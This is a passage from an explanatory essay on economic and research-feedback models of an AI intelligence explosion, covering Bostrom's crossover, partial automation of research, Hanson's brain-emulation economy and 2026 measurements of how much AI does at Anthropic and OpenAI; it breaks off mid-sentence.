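By this calculation, a million ordinary researchers are worth more than a single brilliant one, even if duplication halves λ. Chan and colleagues expect even larger workforces.

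λ could be higher or lower for AI researchers than for people. Eth and Davidson expect copies to work together better. One AI researcher can draw up a plan and then copy itself, so every member of the team already understands the plan, and copies can share databases in a way that people cannot share memories. But copies of one program have the same training and probably the same habits of thought, so they may duplicate each other's work more than a varied group of people would. The historical estimates are little help, because economists have tested these equations in fields that grew by a few per cent a year, and λ may not stay constant in a jump from thousands of researchers to millions.

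The table also treats brilliance as more of the same ability that ordinary researchers have. That is reasonable for work where many small gains add up, such as fixing errors or tuning a training run, but less reasonable for a discovery that needs one unusual idea. If each of a million researchers has an independent one-in-a-million chance of having the idea, someone will have it about 63 per cent of the time. If they are all copies with the same blind spot, a million attempts may be no more likely to succeed than one. Chan and colleagues accept that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace a single genius.

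Someone also has to recognise the good idea among a million candidates. In much of AI research, a computer can do this by measuring whether a change makes training faster. If each test takes little compute, a large number of human-level AI researchers can try everything and keep what works. If each test is a large training run, they can try very few ideas, and good judgement about which to test becomes more valuable than another hundred thousand copies. The case for needing smarter researchers, rather than more of them, is therefore strongest where chips for experiments are scarce.

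Chan and colleagues point out that if genius is hard to replace, a gain in ability adds more to research than their estimate of *r* allows, so the true *r* is higher. But that helps only a laboratory whose systems are getting cleverer. If genius is hard to replace, an explosion is also less likely to start from numbers alone, because a crowd of ordinary researchers may be unable to find the first few improvements that matter.

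A company would probably not test the pure version of the software-only model. When researchers find a cheaper way to train AI, they can use it to make the existing AI cheaper to run or to train a better one at the old cost. Eth and Davidson observe that developers are usually more excited by the better one. Forethought argues that a group of smarter systems will often achieve far more than a group of older systems twice the size. The first generation of AI researchers might be no cleverer than the people they replaced, but a company would have little reason to keep the second generation at that level if it could make them smarter.

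## Research that is only partly automated

The software-only model starts when AI systems can do every task in AI research. A company would reach that point gradually, perhaps handing over coding first and the choice of experiments last. An intelligence explosion might begin before then, depending on how much the work still done by people slows down the rest.

### Crossover

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the speed of a machine's improvement as a ratio:

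rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort spent improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The effort comes from the system itself, the project building it and the rest of the world. *Crossover* is the point at which the system contributes more than the other two together.

Bostrom expected a machine to match an ordinary adult first and to reach crossover some time later. But his definition compares the amount of work done by AI with the amount done by humans, so it doesn't set a particular level of intelligence. AI systems that do as much research as 2,000 people are past crossover in a project where humans do the work of 1,500, and well short of it in one where humans do the work of 10,000. They could also be past it and still be useless at some research tasks.

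*Superintelligence 6*, a post for a reading group on the book, uses Google to show how far an ordinary project is from crossover. If Google made its search engine 10 per cent faster, employees who search for a couple of minutes a day would save about 0.05 per cent of their working time. Google's products would have to do nearly everything for its staff, even organise their thoughts, before improving the products by 10 per cent made staff almost 10 per cent more productive.

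Bostrom thought crossover would lead to explosive growth under a fairly wide range of assumptions. In one of his examples, intelligence doubles every 18 months before crossover, doubles again in the seven and a half months after it, and becomes infinite 18 months after crossover. But the example assumes that recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, and this assumption matters more than crossover. If a system's contribution is proportional to its intelligence, Bostrom's ratio implies that the elasticity of progress is the system's share of the total effort minus the percentage by which recalcitrance rises when intelligence rises by 1 per cent. Progress accelerates when the elasticity is above 1.

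| Change in recalcitrance when intelligence rises by 1% | Elasticity when AI does 10% of the work | At 50% (crossover) | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 0.5% | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| None | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Falls by 0.5% | 0.6 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Falls by 1% (Bostrom's example) | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

Acceleration starts at crossover only in the third row. In Bostrom's example, it is already under way while people still do nine-tenths of the work. With constant recalcitrance, acceleration never starts, and even a machine that does all the work improves at a steady exponential rate.

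Bostrom had reasons to expect low recalcitrance near the human level. For instance, a machine that had just learned to read well could absorb the whole internet, and its owners could buy it more hardware. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, one participant objects that developers would probably have made these gains before machines reached the human level. That is roughly what happened with language models, which learned from much of the internet long before they could do research.

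### A gradual start

A post from the blog Planned Obsolescence, republished on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an explosion could begin before any single superintelligence exists. It criticises a picture that many readers take from Good, in which people do all the research until they build a superintelligence, which then does all of it. When the post was written, in the time of GPT-4, researchers were already giving small jobs to language models, and one put off all coding until a six-hour ChatGPT outage ended.

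On this account, today's models make the next generation slightly easier to build. That generation can handle harder tasks, so researchers hand over more of the work, and progress speeds up further with each generation. AI systems eventually do all the work, but progress may already be much faster by then.

This describes the years since better than the two-phase picture does. However, the post assumes that each round's extra help outweighs the growing difficulty of the research, and it leaves open how much of the acceleration comes before AI can do everything. Help from AI can grow for years while the loop strength, *k*, stays below 1.

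### The tasks that remain

If AI cannot do some research tasks, people must, and everything else may have to wait for them. Bostrom's approach misses this because it adds human and machine effort together, as if an hour of one could always replace an hour of the other. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI does 50 hours' worth of the work instantly. People still need the other 50 hours, so the project finishes twice as fast. In general, if a project needs all its tasks in fixed proportion and a share *s* of the work no longer takes any time, research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), however clever or numerous the machines are. Automating 90 per cent of the work would therefore make research ten times faster.

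The automated share, *s*, has to be measured in researchers' time. If coding takes 30 per cent of their hours and AI does 80 per cent of the coding, *s* is 0.24 and research goes only about 1.3 times as fast.

A laboratory can partly get round the limit by shifting work towards the tasks that have become easy. If running a small test takes almost no effort but designing a good one still takes a person's time, researchers can run a hundred careless tests instead of five careful ones. Davidson (2023) allowed for this in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. His best guess, based on weak evidence, was that unlimited AI labour could speed up research by at most 1/(1 − *s*)³.

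| Share of tasks automated | Speed-up with fixed proportions | Greatest speed-up on Davidson's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

The right-hand column gives an upper limit, which a laboratory gets near only if it can run an enormous number of AI workers. Davidson's guess corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of two-thirds, and fixed proportions correspond to a σ of zero. There is no upper limit if σ is 1 or more.

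The last tasks to be automated matter most in both columns. With fixed proportions, automating the first half of the work doubles the speed of research, and so does going from 90 to 95 per cent. A laboratory could therefore automate a great deal of its work with little gain in speed, then speed up sharply as it automates the last few per cent.

If the automated share stops rising, the ceiling stops rising too, and progress must eventually slow as the problems get harder. A loop that begins during partial automation can therefore last only if the automated share keeps growing. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model of software and hardware research in which fast enough automation can in principle cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

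### From a fifth of the work to all of it

Davidson's takeoff ends when AI reaches the human level, which is where Bostrom's begins. He measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from the change and could make it within a year if they gave it priority. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does the task.

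Davidson admits that the starting point is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5 per cent, and at 50 per cent AI might already have transformed the economy. At 20 per cent, AI could add about ten trillion dollars a year to world output.

He then estimates how long the transition takes by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more *effective compute* (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) it takes to train the AI at the end than the AI at the start. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, but he considers anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. The speed is how fast effective compute grows, which depends on spending, better chips and better algorithms. AI helps with all three as it takes over more tasks. On his best guesses, the transition takes about 12 years without AI's help and about five with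 it.

When Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions, the median crossing took 2.9 years, and the middle 80 per cent took between 0.8 and 12.5 years. His personal estimate had nearly the same median but a wider range, 0.3 to 20 years, because the model leaves out sudden jumps in ability and delays in putting AI to use. He expected that less than a year after the end point, AI would be far better than people at nearly everything.

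The simulations also show what happens along the way. The table gives median doubling times, in years.

| Time before AI could do all cognitive tasks | Algorithmic efficiency | Computing power per dollar | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.9 | 3.1 | 21.1 |
| 5 years | 2.4 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A year before AI can do everything, algorithms are doubling in efficiency about every ten weeks. Most of the acceleration in this table comes in the last two years, but all of it happens while people can still do things that AI cannot. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep but has no sudden steps.

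Outside inputs also grow in Davidson's model, so the table does not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. Human labour in software research rises by about 25 per cent a year once the world notices what AI is worth, and spending on chips and training rises too. AI's help makes the crossing about two and a half times as fast, but a feedback loop well below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration could have an effect that large.

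Some of the model's inputs are also out of date. Davidson assumed that algorithmic efficiency initially doubled every two and a half years, which he called conservative, but several estimates for language models and image recognition put the doubling time at seven to nine months. Faster initial progress would shorten the transition.

The blog post *Intermediate Superintelligence*, also from the GPT-4 period, gives a reason to expect a slower and less even transition. Differences in skill compound within a task. For example, a programmer whose plan has twice as many steps, and who takes twice as long over each, needs four times as long overall. A modest gain in ability can therefore take AI from hopeless to competent at a given task within one generation. But AI will master the easier tasks first, and the last are likely to be novel ones that need several layers of planning. The post predicts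 that the transition will take years, if not decades, because AI research also has to wait for hardware and data.

The post's doubts about AI's programming ability now look wrong, but its point about the order of tasks still holds. The last tenth of the work consists of tasks that every earlier system failed at, so the pace at which AI took over the rest may be a poor guide to how soon it will automate them.

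### More tasks and more workers

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out when partly automated research can lead to runaway progress with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. The model separates progress in *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in *efficiency*, how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. Doing a task better counts as efficiency rather than capability.

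The split is a response to models that treat all research labour as interchangeable. Such models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, no number of AI workers can make up for a task that AI cannot do.

Let *L* be the number of human researchers, *X* the amount of AI labour in human equivalents, and α the share of tasks that AI can do. If people do only the tasks that AI cannot, research output is

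*R* = [α^(1/σ) *X*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) *L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Once α exceeds *X*/(*L* + *X*), AI labour is spread so thinly that people are more productive if they return to help with the automated tasks, and *R* equals *L* + *X*. The table applies this to a laboratory whose human researchers alone would produce 1 unit of research, with σ set to Tadepalli's main value of 0.61.

| AI labour compared with human labour | Output if AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
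|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 10,000 times | 5.9 | 315 | about 7,800 |

In the top row, a wider range of tasks adds nothing because the laboratory only divides the same computing power among more kinds of work. Output therefore never exceeds what all the people and machines could do together. If efficiency doesn't improve, the AI workforce cannot grow, and a workforce of fixed size makes slower progress as ideas get harder to find. In the 50 per cent column, making AI labour a hundred times more plentiful raises output only from 5.5 to 5.9, because people still have to do the other half of the work. Even unlimited AI labour could not raise output above *L*/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)), which is 5.9 in this case. When σ is zero, this becomes the 1/(1 − *s*) limit.

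A runaway process therefore needs both kinds of progress. Technology, *A*, improves by the same equation as in the software-only model, with *R* as the research input. As before, λ describes how well researchers work side by side, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in *A* makes AI labour η (eta) per cent more efficient and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ (mu) per cent. Progress accelerates indefinitely if, and only if,

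λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

When η is 1, the first condition is that λ must exceed β, as in fully automated research. The second concerns the human bottleneck and is harder to meet when tasks are poor substitutes for one another. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, each 1 per cent rise in technology must make AI labour more than 0.75 per cent more efficient. The same rise must also shrink the human-only share by more than 0.29 per cent if σ is 0.61, or by more than 0.75 per cent if σ is zero. The weaker of these two kinds of progress sets the long-run pace.

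### What recent data imply

Tadepalli expresses both conditions as rates of return. When cumulative research effort doubles, efficiency and the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research must each double more than once. The return for efficiency is close to *r*, the returns to software research, except that it concerns the cost of running AI instead of training it.

Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. These rates give a return of 1.07, just above the threshold.

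Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes in half of its attempts, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli then uses the times humans take on METR's tasks to estimate how much work is longer than a given length. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human-only work. After excluding the part of the trend that comes from larger training runs, Tadepalli puts the return at 3.45.

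Neither figure is precise. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress runs away | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The more robust finding is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of draws. On this evidence, how fast AI is getting cheaper to run at a given standard matters more than the usual question of which tasks it still cannot do.

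Three of the four estimates of efficiency growth lie between 2.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year. The fourth, which counts only improvements that help small models as much as large ones, is less than 10 per cent a year. Excluding the fourth, while keeping the relative weights of the others unchanged, raises the efficiency return from 1.07 to about 1.26, whereas using it alone would lower the return to about 0.1. Uncertainty about this growth rate accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, and all the other inputs together account for 24 per cent.

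The capability figure is less reliable than it looks. It assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer, but real systems, such as GPT-6 with its debugging failures, are much less regular. The estimate of how much work consists of long tasks is based on 15 tasks of more than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. Research projects that last months are far outside that range. If the final tasks are different in kind, as *Intermediate Superintelligence* suggests, the share of work that only humans can do could stop shrinking while the time horizon keeps growing.

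Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so a shortage of chips could still hold back a laboratory that met both conditions.

### A runaway process that still needs people

In Tadepalli's model, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and technology still becomes infinite in finite time when both conditions hold. Partly automated research can therefore meet the strictest test, which is self-sustaining acceleration, and even the definition of an explosion that Cunningham and colleagues use. The number of human researchers doesn't have to grow, but research would stop without them, because every task is necessary and machines can't do some of them. So partial automation cannot meet Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement, which requires a system to develop its successor fully autonomously.

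Partly automated research could more easily meet the looser definition of an intelligence explosion, which is years of advances in months or less. If research tasks must be done in fixed proportions and 90 per cent of the work is automated, research could go ten times as fast until harder problems slow it down. If AI then made no progress on the last tenth, the acceleration would end, but Chan and colleagues could still count the burst as an intelligence explosion.

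Crossover is less informative than either. A laboratory that has automated just over half its work has passed crossover, but if its tasks must be done in fixed proportions, its research goes only about twice as fast as before.

The AI systems in a partly automated laboratory would still fail at some tasks that people can do, so they would not be recognisably more intelligent than people. Judging whether progress was running away would require testing them repeatedly to see how fast the number of such tasks was shrinking, and how fast the cost of the tasks they could already do was falling.

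## Hanson's economy of copied human minds

The feedback loops in the earlier models depend mainly on research. Robin Hanson describes one that depends on factories and could transform the world even if no machine ever became cleverer than a person. His machines are *brain emulations*, or *ems*. To make one, engineers would scan a particular human brain, record the features and connections of its cells, and build a computer model that processes signals in the same way. If the copy were good enough, it would behave much like the original person. Hanson points out in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) that an em could do only what the original brain can already do, though perhaps faster.

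Ems would matter because they would be cheap to copy. Hanson guesses that the first em might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy only millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagines employers also saving on training by teaching one em a job and then copying it a million times.

In the blog post *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson estimated that ems would arrive within roughly a century, before ordinary human-level AI, which he thought would take centuries at past rates of progress. This order now looks wrong, because nobody has emulated a human brain, while AI systems trained on data already do some of the work of AI researchers. But his economic argument requires only machines that can replace human workers and be manufactured quickly, so it also applies to other kinds of AI.

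### Workers made in factories

A modern economy can add machines much faster than it can add skilled people, so each new machine has fewer people to run it and adds less to output. Suppose output is proportional to the square root of the product of the number of machines and the number of workers. Doubling the machines alone raises output by 41 per cent, while doubling both doubles it. A thousand times as many machines with the same workers would raise output only about 32-fold. Hanson argues in *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015) that this is why industrial economies have had to grow mostly through better technology.

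Ems would end the shortage of workers, because a factory that makes computers would in effect be making workers too. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson describes the result as an AK model, named after the formula *Y* = *AK*, in which output *Y* is proportional to capital *K*. If a set of machines and ems can build an identical set in two months, and the owners devote all their output to building more, the economy grows 64-fold in a year. If they consume half the output, it still grows about elevenfold.

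Growth of this kind is very fast, but copying alone doesn't make it accelerate. The economy jumps from one steady growth rate to a much higher one, at which each doubling takes as long as the last. It would therefore fail the test of self-sustaining acceleration, though the difference might not matter to people used to the old economy.

Few employers want an em while renting one costs more than hiring a person. Once the rent falls well below human wages, the jump begins and ems quickly take over most jobs, though they are no more intelligent than before. Bowden's objection to human-level machines, that people are easier to make, would hold only until then.

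Hanson compares machines taking over human tasks to a rising sea. The tasks at which people have the greatest advantage stand on the highest ground, and the water rises as machines get cheaper or better. Because an em's abilities resemble a person's, most human tasks would lie at about the same height, so a small further rise would flood nearly all of them.

### How fast the economy might grow

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, made a deliberately cautious estimate. In his model, output rises by 0.25 per cent when labour rises by 1 per cent, by 0.02 per cent when ordinary computers do, and by 0.5 per cent when all other capital does. Technology in general improves by 1 per cent a year and the population grows by 1.5 per cent. The price of computers halves every two years, a continuous rate of 34.7 per cent a year. The yearly growth of the economy is then

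without machine workers: (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%

with machine workers: (1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

The top of each fraction adds up the outside sources of growth. The bottom reflects reinvestment, since higher output pays for more capital, which raises output again. Machine workers change both. The supply of labour now depends on computers, whose price falls by nearly 35 per cent a year, instead of on a population growing by 1.5 per cent a year, and this multiplies the growth rate by about five. The economy can also produce its own labour, which roughly doubles the rate again.

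The division has the same form as the formula 1/(1 − *k*) for a chain reaction below its threshold, with 0.52 in place of *k* before the change and 0.77 after it. The economy therefore grows ten times as fast even though its feedback loop is still too weak for runaway growth. The model has no term for the machines' intelligence.

| Assumption | Time for world output to double |
|---|---|
| People do all the work that needs human-level intelligence | 16 years |
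| Machines can replace every worker | 18 months |
| The same, but people keep jobs worth a fifth of labour's contribution | 27 months |
| Machines can replace every worker, and each input has a 20% larger effect on output | under 6 months |

The last row shows how sensitive the model is to its assumption about returns to scale. Hanson assumed that doubling every input would less than double output, but he notes that growth theorists often assume output would at least double. In that case, the denominator falls to zero or below once machines replace workers, and growth keeps accelerating.

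Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with experience instead of at a fixed rate. Growth then runs away once machines have taken over only about 4 per cent of labour's contribution to output, long before they could do most jobs. The exact figure means little because it depends heavily on how much cheaper computers get with experience. If Hanson's number for this effect were 0.8 instead of 0.89, the threshold would be about 14 per cent.

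Hanson bases his more dramatic forecasts on history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) described world output since two million BC as a combination of three steady growth rates. By his later figures, output doubled about every quarter of a million years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial age. The growth rate therefore jumped roughly 250-fold and then 60-fold. If the next jump is similar, he wrote in 2008, output will double in a week to a month. His own figures imply a slower range, from about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60).

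Two jumps are weak evidence for the size of a third. In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, a commentator finds the extrapolation "a bit hard to swallow". An early projection from the same history gave a median forecast that output would start doubling every one or two years around 2025, but the world economy still grows by only a few per cent a year. The argument from factories is better because it explains why growth would jump. Its weakness is that nobody knows how quickly a whole economy of machines could build a copy of itself, including mines and power stations.

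### Software, chip design and chip factories

Hanson argues that if an intelligence explosion needs machines at least as clever as people, it will come only after factory-made workers have transformed the economy. This assumes that machines will be able to do factory work by the time they can do AI research. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill instead expect AI companies to automate their own research first, because it takes place entirely on computers and the companies can generate the training data themselves, while robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

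They divide the making of AI into three feedback loops. The table gives their rough estimates of how likely each loop is to accelerate progress by itself and how far it could raise effective compute before reaching physical limits.

| Loop | Work that machines take over | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About three months to train a new model | 50% | A trillion-fold |
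| Chip technology | Research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% | A million-fold |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, including mining and transport | Years to build a factory | 80% | 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth |

They put the chance of acceleration at 90 per cent if all three loops are running, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war. Capturing all the sun's energy from space would allow chip production to grow another billion-fold.

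None of the loops requires machines that are better than people. The software and chip technology loops need AI that matches human researchers in those fields. The chip production loop needs a wider range of abilities because robots must also do physical work, but they don't have to be better than the miners and builders they replace.

The loop in which robots build more robots is the most likely to accelerate, and it depends least on cleverness. If twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones in the same time, growth is exponential, as in Hanson's AK model. Any improvement in robot design, however small, then makes each doubling quicker than the last. Growth might not accelerate if scarce minerals take more and more work to extract, but Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill reply that innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past. The software loop, by comparison, needs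 a steady supply of new ideas.

The delays could become much shorter. Fruit flies, brains included, double in number within days, so biology already copies a kind of computer quickly. If effective compute doubled every day, progress would be about a hundred times as fast as in recent years. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill treat this as a theoretical limit, and a fly's brain, unlike a chip, cannot run arbitrary programs.

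In one scenario they describe, software and chip technology are too weak to accelerate progress by themselves. The factory loop then starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up until effective compute doubles within months. In another, a burst of software progress stops after about a thousandfold gain, and the factory loop drives progress later. In both, AI far beyond human ability appears only after long delays and a great expansion of industry.

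Outsiders would notice this kind of explosion more easily than one in software, because a company can keep its best model secret but can hardly hide thousands of new factories, mines and power stations.

### When only research skill accelerates

Hanson's machines can do most jobs but never need to get smarter. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow from broad abilities, which allows a nearly opposite case in which AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms while its broader abilities and the economy do not accelerate.

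The outcome depends on how much of each gain in algorithmic efficiency carries over to these broader abilities. If a 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes AI 0.5 per cent better at ordinary work, the pass-through is 0.5. If the pass-through is constant, broad abilities accelerate whenever efficiency does. If it falls as efficiency rises, they may slow down instead. They still accelerate if the elasticity that governs efficiency, minus the percentage by which the pass-through falls for each 1 per cent gain in efficiency, is above 1.

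For example, suppose the elasticity is 1.2, and the pass-through starts at 1 and falls by 0.3 per cent for each 1 per cent gain in efficiency. Subtracting 0.3 from 1.2 gives 0.9. By the time efficiency has risen a thousandfold, it is growing four times as fast as at the start, but broad ability is growing at only half its initial rate. However much efficiency rises, broad ability can rise no more than about 28-fold.

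A shortage of data could cause such a fall. A computer can mark a million attempts to speed up a program, but nobody has a million marked examples of how to run a school well. AI might therefore surpass people at optimising algorithms long before it could replace them in most other work.

People outside the laboratory might then notice little except lower prices for the AI they already use. Low prices matter a great deal in Hanson's model, but only because his machines can replace a worker. Making AI a thousand times cheaper does little for a job it cannot do. The effects would still be large in some fields. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI might solve long-standing puzzles in mathematics, and that computational chemistry might produce new materials, while messier fields advance slowly.

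The research loop could also produce just a temporary burst of growth if AI can improve only some of the processes needed to train a model.

### Whether the whole economy has to explode

Better AI earns more revenue, which buys chips and data that make AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops to the research loop and find that progress accelerates when their combined strength is above 1. If AI's own research gives a *k* of 0.7, spending on data and computers for training might add 0.2, and spending on chips for experiments and AI researchers another 0.2, for a total of 1.1. The computers no longer count as an outside input, because AI's earnings pay for them. In principle, spending on training and data could be enough by itself, even if AI did no research.

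Individual companies already benefit from this loop. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, although most of the money these companies spend still comes from investors. The effect is hard to find in the wider economy. They cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

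Vinding thinks that an intelligence explosion would depend on the wider economy from the beginning. He doubts the common assumption that human engineers are by far the main limit on building better machines. Engineers already work within a large system of tools, some of which do calculations that no person could. Even with a million times as many programmers, he argues, progress would soon have to wait for hardware and energy. Producing these faster means advancing the whole economy, which people are already trying to do with the help of machines. So whether intelligence can explode depends on whether the economy can, and Vinding sees recent trends in economic growth and hardware as a reason for doubt.

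Ramez Naam's point about Google, which Vinding cites in support, also applies to Intel. Intel's chips improve the computers used to design its next chips, yet the company's growth has slowed.

Hanson could accept nearly all of this. He is also sceptical that greater intelligence would reinforce itself. He argues that people can imagine millions of feedback loops in an economy, but history contains perhaps five great jumps in growth, so any particular loop probably won't cause the next one. But he can answer Vinding's last step. Intel, like every other company in the growth statistics, had to hire from a human population that grows by about 1 per cent a year. Those trends come from an economy with scarce labour, so they are weak evidence about one in which factories can make workers.

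This reply works only if the machines can do nearly everything, including the mining and building that Vinding's bottlenecks involve. In Hanson's model, output still doubles every 27 months when people do a fifth of the work, but his equation has an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, so abundant machines can make up for scarce people. If the economy needed all its jobs in fixed proportions, total output could grow only as fast as the people doing the last fifth of the work could increase their own output. AI that replaced only office workers would do little to answer Vinding's objection.

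AI might also transform the world without an intelligence explosion. In about three years it went from struggling to add long numbers to writing original mathematical proofs, and few people would call that an explosion. If progress continues at a similar pace, AI may surpass people in most fields within years or decades. This steady improvement could still cause rapid upheaval in one industry after another, because employers tend to ignore a new technology until it is good enough for a particular job and then adopt it quickly, as manufacturers did with electric power. A sudden rise in output would therefore not prove that AI had begun to improve itself at a runaway pace.

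## The feedback loop as measured at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies can observe things that economic statistics miss, such as how much of the companies' research their own systems do and how capable their unreleased models are. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published some of this information, and that autumn Anthropic let outside researchers examine much more of it.

Claude, Anthropic's family of models, writes most of the company's code, but that is a poor measure of speed because people may still decide what to build and check the result. The share of all research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used Claude itself to rate the work, so Claude's errors of judgement could distort the figure.

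If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The rise in Claude's share since February is more striking than its current level. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude already leads, which is doubtful if companies automate the easier tasks first.

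In September OpenAI claimed to have built an "automated research intern". It meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. Among the four- to eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully, more than half still needed a person to intervene. OpenAI's next goal is a system that can make progress on deep learning by itself, which it hopes to have by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

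AI does worse at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering in two case studies, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to give a failure rate, and both companies have built better models since. Still, the agents could run experiments but could not turn them into research that specialists would accept.

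Smaller research decisions seem to be easier for AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of decisions its models and human researchers made during AI research. The models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. A system that chooses the next step well may still be bad at planning a whole project.

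### How much faster people work

AI can also speed up research by helping the people who do it. Estimates of how much it helps them differ widely.

| What people measured | Increase | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved lines of code per Anthropic engineer per day, from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | 8-fold | Company records |
| Productivity of Anthropic staff using Mythos Preview | 4-fold | Staff survey |
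| Productivity of Anthropic staff using its best internal model in October 2026 | 12-fold | Informal polls and interviews |
| Value of technical workers' output in early 2026 | 1.4- to 2-fold | Survey of people in several workplaces |

Anthropic concedes that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. The twelvefold figure is about double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a model called Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence. Staff had put little effort into their answers, and a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

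METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in its review of the company's February risk report. It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing, and noted that people find it hard to estimate such effects accurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the important possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

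The last row of the table comes from a survey in which METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. The median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but the gain in value was smaller. The two can differ because a programmer who now runs three analyses instead of one may get little value from the extra two. Participants estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027.

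Even a real fourfold gain in productivity would not make AI progress four times as fast, because faster researchers still have to wait for computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* counts AI help as a fourfold gain only if it is worth as much as having every employee think, write, code and hold meetings four times as fast. Its best guess is that such a gain would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. The post doubts that Anthropic's staff gained this much, and its author would expect fully automated coding far sooner if they had.

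### The threshold of 15 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues use figures like these to estimate the loop strength, *k*. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. In their calculation, *k* is the product of three factors:

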